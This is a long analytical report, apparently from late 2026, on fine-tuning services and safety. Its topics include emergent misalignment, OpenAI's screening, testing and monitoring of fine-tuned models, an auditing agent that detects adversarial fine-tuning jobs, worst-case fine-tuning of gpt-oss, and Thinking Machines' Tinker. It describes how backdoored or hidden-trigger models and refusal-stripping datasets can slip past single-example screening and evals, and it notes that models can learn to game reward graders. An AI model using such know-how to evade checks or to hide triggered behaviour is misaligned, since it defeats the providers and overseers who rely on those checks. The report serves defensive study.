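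But most open-weight models would not have shown the effect. Of the 12 that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. All 12 became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, so even small models can show the effect once researchers know which data to use. In early 2025 nobody knew this, and the group was using insecure code for another purpose. If it had only had open weights, it would have needed to pick one of the few susceptible models to find the effect.

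Researchers could have found the effect without the fine-tuning service, since one open-weight model of the time, a Qwen coding model, also showed it. But the service made the discovery more likely, and it let researchers show that the weakness was present in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. An experiment on the Qwen model could only have suggested that the product had the same weakness.

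Outsiders no longer need OpenAI to work on very large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted service, for both of its Qwen models. Repeating such experiments on OpenAI's own models will soon be harder. According to a company email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, even existing customers cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027.

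## OpenAI's fine-tuning service, its checks and its closure

The outside experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI opened in August 2023 and is now closing. OpenAI screens each customer's data, tests the finished model, monitors its use and acts against accounts that break its rules. Each check can miss a customer who is careful enough. The most promising published alternative, an AI agent that audits the whole fine-tuning job, caught 56.2% of harmful jobs in tests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If malicious jobs are rare, most of the customers it flags will still be innocent.

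### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to reward-based fine-tuning

OpenAI first offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $8 per million training tokens. On August 20, 2024, it added GPT-4o at $25 per million. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes GPT-4o fine-tuning as one of the features developers had requested most. Any developer on a paid plan could use it, and for about the first month every organisation got a million free training tokens a day.

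OpenAI added fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, in three sizes, in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers must supply at least ten examples, and OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples removed most of its refusals.

All these models learned from example answers. OpenAI offered reward-based fine-tuning for o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A grader, which can be a simple text comparison or another model, scores each answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and warns that a model can learn to earn high scores without giving correct answers.

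OpenAI never offered self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-5 or its successors. The newest models that customers could fine-tune, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were both released in April 2025.

### What each check can see

OpenAI screens the data before training starts, including the data for reward-based jobs. In 2023 it passed all training data through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system based on GPT-4. Screening can stop an openly harmful job, but it cannot show how the examples will change the model, and it let through all the data in the 2023 experiment. Two 2025 studies showed that checks on single examples can fail: *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) and *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, from the nonprofit FAR.AI).

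Screening can also reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the service rejected a dataset as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. The same data had caused no problem with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of it. The customer could not find out what had triggered the rejection. A fuller explanation would help honest customers correct their data, but it would also make the screening easier to evade.

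After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The documentation does not give the thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell how much harmful behaviour a passing model may still show.

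These tests can catch harm that isn't visible in the training data, including when fine-tuning accidentally makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. But they cover only the questions OpenAI asks, and none of the 13 categories is specifically about deception or hostility to humanity, which outside researchers look for when they test for emergent misalignment. A model that misbehaves only under a condition known to the person who trained it may also pass them.

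The results are not always consistent either. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed the tests, although an earlier version trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, OpenAI can monitor requests and answers. This is the best chance of catching a model that gives harmful answers only under a hidden condition, because anyone who wants those answers has to meet the condition in a request. But that request may be hard to recognise, and the model may already have answered by the time OpenAI reacts. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it promised to run automated safety tests on fine-tuned models continuously and to monitor their use, but gave few details.

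OpenAI has published more about how it monitors its newer models. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also act against a single user of a customer's product, first by delaying answers while it runs further checks and then by blocking that user. It currently takes such action over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. Customers cannot fine-tune GPT-5, so OpenAI may use a different procedure for fine-tuned models.

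When OpenAI blocks an account, the user also loses access to the fine-tuned model, because the weights never leave OpenAI's computers. The user keeps any answers the model has already given and may open a new account, as OpenAI warns its customers. Enforcement can also affect researchers, as the Canadian government team found, because their test questions resemble misuse. OpenAI has a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences that needs less restricted models.

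### The 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework

The checks above apply to models that customers have fine-tuned, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing its own models for risks of catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" without safeguards, to estimate the worst a model could do after someone had adapted it for harm.

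OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) narrowed the commitment. OpenAI would still test a version of each model that almost never refuses, but it would otherwise match its tests to the access it expected users to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model "if the weights will be released".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned versions. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Adler accused it, in a post on X, of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The article includes no reply from OpenAI to his criticism.

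The framework partly addresses Adler's criticism. It lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under review, if the change means that OpenAI's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Testing a version that almost never refuses also shows what someone could get by removing the refusals, but not what they could get by training the model on specialised data to make it better at a dangerous task. Adler's criticism therefore holds for closed models with hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI may still fine-tune them in its own tests, but it no longer makes a general promise to do so.

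The change mattered less in practice than it might have, because OpenAI did not open its later models to fine-tuning. The main exception is GPT-4.1. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI released it without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, saying it was not a frontier model.

### An AI agent that audits the whole job

A dataset may look harmless one example at a time, and the resulting model may behave well on standard questions. To find the harm, an auditor has to read the data, work out what it might be for and test the model accordingly. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) describes an AI agent that does this. The agent is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without further training, equipped with written instructions and a set of tools. It receives the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned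 model, investigates in whatever order it chooses, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider flags any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

The agent can read single examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models, and write and run short programs. It can also run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, either unchanged or adapted to something it has found in the data. Adapting them proved especially useful. In one audit, the agent inferred from three training examples the condition under which the fine-tuned model would misbehave. When it recreated that condition and put a harmful question to both models, the original model gave a confused reply and the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

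Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, and the existing defences had stopped none of them. The researchers had made these eight with published methods, including subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher and training on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The other five were harmless models trained on two general collections of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the teaching version of the insecure-code data.

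The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set produced 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that ended in a flag, with a different flagging threshold in each of the three columns. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of harmless models that ended in a flag.

| What the agent could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
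|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the data and its own programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined, using training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

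With the full set of tools, the agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly three times its rate with the standard requests alone. It detected each of the eight harmful models at least once.

The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, detection with the full set of tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%. Under the same standard, the agent detected 45.3% without the summary and its own programs. Even zero false alarms in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the 20 audits of each model are not independent evidence about other customers' jobs.

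Combining audits made the results steadier. Ten agents audited a model separately, then another read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question both models, this method detected 49.4% with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

### Where the auditing agent fails

Subliminal learning was the hardest attack for the agent to detect, because the training data contains only numbers. When the agent did flag that model, it often misidentified the attack. It also had trouble when only a few examples in a large dataset were harmful, until the researchers gave it a summary of the whole dataset.

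The agent gave some of its highest scores to a model with a hidden trigger. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included descriptions of such models. All eight methods came from published work, so the agent might do worse against a new one. The researchers tried to distract it with misleading data and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

Some of the false alarms had reasonable causes. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Training on general helpful answers can weaken refusals, as the 2023 study found. A provider looking for malicious customers would want to ignore such cases, but the customers would probably want to know about them. Other high scores were mistakes. The agent rated the protein model as risky because it mistook the training data for false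 medical information. A more capable agent won't necessarily make fewer such errors, since it may also be better at provoking a harmless model into giving a harmful answer.

The choice of auditing model also matters. When the auditor could only read the training data and question both models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers could not use Anthropic's more powerful Claude Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material that an auditor has to examine.

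Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. An audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while training a test model cost $120 on average. The full set of tools costs more. Egler and colleagues released the agent's code, but they say it needs more work before a provider could rely on it.

### How many flagged jobs would be innocent

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious, giving 100 malicious jobs and 99,900 harmless ones. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent flags about 56 of the malicious jobs and misses 44. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 harmless jobs. About 95% of the 1,055 flagged jobs are therefore harmless, or roughly 18 for every malicious one.

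In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here that is 0.000562 / (0.000562 + 0.00999), or about 5.3%.

Better detection alone would barely change this. An agent that caught all 100 malicious jobs would still flag 999 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags would be wrong. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about one in 1,800 for half of the flagged jobs to be malicious, and measuring a rate that low would require auditing many thousands of harmless jobs. The share of false flags also depends on how common malicious jobs are. If one job in 100 were malicious, about 64% of flagged jobs would be harmless.

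A provider that banned every flagged customer would therefore punish mostly innocent people. It would be more useful to have a person review each flagged job. In the example, reviewers would have 1,055 jobs to check instead of 100,000, and about one in 19 would be malicious instead of one in 1,000. They would not see the 44 malicious jobs that the agent missed. Running the same agent again on the flagged jobs would help less than it would if its errors were independent, because it may misunderstand the same harmless dataset each time.

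### Why and when OpenAI is closing the service

OpenAI announced the wind-down on May 7, 2026, citing demand and cost, not misuse. The company wrote in an email, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that writing better prompts had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. It said it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

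This was a quick change of direction. In August 2024 OpenAI had promised to keep expanding its options for customising models, and its 2025 guide for businesses still recommended fine-tuning. Some customers suspected other motives. One guessed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was short of computing power, in the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Another thought the company might be saving money, also without offering evidence, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

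OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes in stages, according to the company and, for the October date, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never used the service |
| July 2, 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
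| October 23, 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, including all fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | New training jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including all fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI promised that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the models they were based on. In October it set January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for the four models in the last row. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last permitted day can use the result for about eight days. In some cases, OpenAI may let developers keep a retired model running on dedicated capacity.

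### What outside researchers lose

OpenAI's reasons make sense for a business that wants answers in a particular format, but they do not apply to safety researchers who study the effects of fine-tuning. Prompting a model cannot show whether its refusals would survive retraining, or whether training it on insecure code would make it hostile on other subjects.

The July cut-off was also harder on researchers than on businesses. A company that used its fine-tuned model every day kept its access, but a research group between projects could lose it after 60 days. Researchers who had not used the service before May 2026 could not start. In the forum thread on the wind-down, one developer complained that OpenAI's products no longer left room for machine-learning experiments.

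Past work will be harder to check once OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI never let customers download fine-tuned weights, so the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment cannot keep their versions of GPT-4o. Unless OpenAI makes an exception, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiment on the same model or query the fine-tuned versions. Research on defences is also affected, because all 13 models used to test the auditing agent came from this service. OpenAI is also closing Evals, its product for testing models.

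Much of this loss came before the announcement. Outsiders have been unable to fine-tune OpenAI's leading models since at least August 2025, when the company released GPT-5. Ending fine-tuning access to GPT-4.1 probably prevents little misuse, because people who want a model without refusals can retrain a newer open-weight one.

### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

When OpenAI announced its wind-down, customers could still fine-tune some closed models from other companies. In May 2026 Sawers, writing for the software company Tessl, reported that businesses could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a similar platform. Sawers did not say which versions. In 2024 the version of Claude open to fine-tuning on Bedrock was Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. Researchers who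 can fine-tune only small or old models can show that a weakness exists, but not whether the company's current products share it.

Microsoft has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. Its documentation from March 2025 describes checks much like OpenAI's. Microsoft scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's notice covers only its own platform, so it does not determine how long Microsoft's service will last.

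## How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test its worst-case risk

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The checks in its fine-tuning service do not cover downloaded models, so OpenAI tested how they could be misused before releasing them. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only slightly better in biology than open-weight models that other companies had already published.

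These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They are good evidence that the release added little risk in August 2025, but they do not establish the limit of what someone could make the model do. The open-weight models of late 2026 are also far more capable than the ones OpenAI used for comparison.

### Measuring what remains without refusals

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will modify the released model, so they measured what gpt-oss could do without its refusals.

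Wallace and colleagues first made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model to be better at biology, and separately at cybersecurity. A skilled attacker might do the same, and someone training a model for ordinary scientific or security work might increase its dangerous abilities by accident. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still promised this kind of test for models whose weights the company would release.

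The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and did not release the resulting models.

OpenAI tested whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability under its framework. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. To see what gpt-oss would add to the models anyone could already download, OpenAI also compared its biology capabilities with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

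### What the fine-tuned model could do

The table compares the fine-tuned versions with human experts and other models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four of the biology tests with OpenAI. Some details come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document published with the models.

| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
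|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up | Below the expert consensus of 80% | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
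| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | Below the expert baseline of 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | No overall comparison | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | Both 0% | Not compared |

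On the long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this ability.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused a test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but within the margin of error. Many of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking. OpenAI's two documents give different results for the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, whereas according to the model card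 no model succeeded even with hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI also considers likely threats and available safeguards when it makes a final judgement of the model's risk, and Wallace and colleagues did not present their study as that judgement.

### Why a weak result sets no upper limit

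The study shows only that this team, with its data, methods and budget, found little danger, not that fine-tuning can't make gpt-oss dangerous. Wallace and colleagues say someone else might find more because the team's specialist data was limited, the software around the model was simple, and further pretraining might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI's failure to improve the cybersecurity results is some evidence that attackers would struggle too. Few attackers have its expertise, and the team tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. But OpenAI had to finish its tests before the release, while an attacker has no deadline and can apply methods invented years later to the same weights.

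An attacker can also make up for the model's lack of skill by running it many times. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The team estimated, by rough extrapolation, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

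Scoring below o3 does not leave a wide safety margin in biology either. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 beat the expert baselines on all but ProtocolQA of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3.

Most of the tests also measured how well the model answered questions, whereas High is defined by what a novice could do with the model's help. Someone without laboratory experience may get little use from good answers, but a model that scores below experts may still help a novice a great deal.

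### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little marginal risk because people could already download models about as capable. This argument would hold even if all the models in the comparison were dangerous.

The comparison is fairly strong evidence about marginal risk. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for the tests but not the other companies' models, so the results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without web access. The team concludes in the abstract of the paper's conference version that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

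But the baseline rose while OpenAI was still testing. At first the team compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI found to be competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. This lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, though gpt-oss itself was no less capable.

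The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up without limit. Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores at most three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best open-weight model available. If the best model scores 40, the next may score 43 and the one after that 46. After ten such releases, the best model could score 70 without any developer breaking the rule.

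Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High threshold would stop the rise if every developer kept to it, but OpenAI's threshold binds only OpenAI. Once another company publishes a model above it, the marginal-risk argument supports releasing equally capable models. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for a company deciding about one model, since the company cannot undo what others have published. A government that can influence many releases should also consider their combined effect.

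### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before it tested gpt-oss. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from another model, o4-mini. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered urgent.

Some of the changes made the results more reliable. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose laboratory procedures are not available online, so a model could not have seen the answers in training. It reported refusals separately from cases where the model was unable to do the task, and explained what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

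OpenAI did not adopt three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI had already done this in some tests and expected little further improvement. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model is High, which OpenAI thought would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how much an open-weight model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless, so the results would not show much about real misuse.

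METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, and METR counted eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close the fine-tuned gpt-oss came to High capability.

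The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also did not consider better-funded developers, such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

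### gpt-oss-safeguard

The weights of gpt-oss can also be used to build safeguards. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to classify text and released the resulting pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that users write their own policies. For example, an online forum's operator gives the model the forum's rules and a message. The model labels whether the message breaks the rules and gives its reasoning, which a moderator can check. If the rules change, the operator can edit the policy without retraining the model.

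The larger version was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models' cost and delay can make it impractical to check every message.

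Open weights let a platform run gpt-oss-safeguard on its own computers, keep its users' messages private and fine-tune the model further for its own purposes. OpenAI did not need open weights to make the models, because it tuned them itself. ROOST, a nonprofit that develops shared online safety tools and worked on the release, calls gpt-oss-safeguard a "permanent shared resource" that nobody can withdraw, which is an advantage for a safeguard.

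According to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data when it made the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, so it considered its worst-case findings for gpt-oss to apply to them too. The classifiers protect only services that choose to use them, so someone who runs gpt-oss at home to cause harm can leave them out.

### The 2025 result beside the models of late 2026

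Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best ones performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not fine-tune the models or make any other special effort to improve their scores, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

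AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) tested the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, matched Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5, released about five months earlier, in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. These networks differ from the five that OpenAI used in 2025, so the scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag between closed and open-weight models using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

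There is less evidence about biology. Closed models have moved well beyond o3. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on its knowledge tests. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) informally compares open-weight and closed models on one harmless laboratory question. A molecular biologist scored the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% each and Claude Opus 5's report at 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader cannot show how dangerous these models are, but the result gives no reason to expect open-weight models to be far behind closed ones.

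OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025 still looks right, and gpt-oss adds even less today because people can download much more capable models. But a developer could now use the same reasoning to justify publishing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available. The 2025 result therefore cannot support a new release. A developer would have to repeat the tests and also compare the new model with a fixed limit.

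Some developers and evaluators still test models without their safeguards. Thinking Machines used worst-case fine-tuning before publishing its Inkling models, and public tools now let outsiders run similar tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an unreleased version of OpenAI's closed flagship model without biological safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop people fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks. Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data is one candidate, but it had little visible effect on gpt-oss, which performed about as well as o4-mini on biology tests despite being trained on about half as much biology data. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight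 biological models* (2026), AISI reports better results for specialised protein models. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

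## Tinker and the staged release of the Inkling models

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in a single step. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposed adding a stage before the weights are released, in which outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's computers and the developer can still revoke their access. Thinking Machines already sold this kind of access through Tinker, and in November it offered a new model, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker without releasing the weights.

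The extra step makes sense, but in November it was unlikely to reveal much. Anyone could fine-tune Inkling 2 Small from the first day, the outside safety tests were unfinished, and the company already planned to publish the weights the following week.

### How Tinker works

Unlike a customer of OpenAI's service, a Tinker customer writes the training program, which runs on the customer's own computer and sends instructions to Thinking Machines. The customer supplies the data, code, loss function and any rewards, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The company provides the processors, schedules the jobs and handles the saved versions of the model, as InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains.

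The program relies on four basic operations.

| Operation | What Tinker does | What passes through the company's computers |
|---|---|---|
| forward_backward | Runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each trainable weight should change | The examples, and numbers that set how strongly to encourage or discourage each one |
| optim_step | Applies the change | Settings such as the size of the step |
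| sample | Generates text with the current version | The request and the answer |
| save_state | Stores the current version, called a checkpoint | The trained weights |

Suppose a customer wants to use rewards to train a model on maths problems. The customer's program samples four answers to a problem, and code on the customer's computer checks them and finds that the first and last are right. The rewards are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 1. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each and sends the answers back to Tinker with the results: +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Tinker then updates the model to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The program moves on to the next problem with the updated model.

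Thinking Machines therefore handles every training example, every answer and every version of the model. It does not need the code that scores the answers, so it may have to infer from the scores what a customer is rewarding. The data arrives in batches during training, and the customer's program can choose each batch based on the last. A provider can't screen a whole dataset in advance if the customer is still creating it, but it can check the batches as they arrive and test the checkpoints.

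Writing such a program takes some skill, though less than it used to. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes how the company asked its first model, Inkling, to train itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, generated the data and a test, ran the training on Tinker and evaluated the result.

### Who can use Tinker, and for what

Tinker opened in October 2025 as a private beta, VentureBeat reported. People joined a waitlist, and the company approved them over time. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggested that this vetting could help stop people from making harmful models. Early users included groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, as well as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

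Thinking Machines ended Tinker's waitlist on December 12, 2025, and let anyone sign up, according to its announcement *Tinker*. The same day, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, then the largest on the service.

Without the waitlist, Thinking Machines depends more on monitoring customers and cutting off their access. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow but do not require the company to review customers' activity and data, automatically or by hand. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the usage policy or creating a security risk. The terms do not commit the company to any particular check, whereas OpenAI's documentation lists the 13 categories in which OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model.

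Thinking Machines also promises not to use customers' data to develop or improve its technology, and to keep the data only as long as it needs to run the service and comply with the law. These promises protect businesses with confidential data. Read literally, they may also stop the company from using the harmful jobs it finds to train a better misuse detector.

Thinking Machines' rules contain no explicit exemption for safety researchers. The usage policy in Tinker's terms prohibits benchmarking the service and anything the company, at its sole discretion, considers harmful. A separate policy, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), covers the company's own models, including downloaded copies, and prohibits disabling a model's safeguards to produce banned content, such as malicious code. A researcher who removes a model's refusals in order to measure its capabilities may well produce such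 content.

The company evidently doesn't want to stop this research, since it does the same kind of work and pays others to do it. But researchers have to either rely on its discretion or get a written exemption, which the model policy allows. The exemption would be safer for them, as the Canadian government team's trouble with OpenAI suggests.

The model policy may also be hard to apply to people who download Inkling. The company published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits use for almost any purpose. In the discussion *Apache-2.0 license clarification* on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, a user questioned how the policy fits with the licence.

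### Hosted fine-tuning as a release stage

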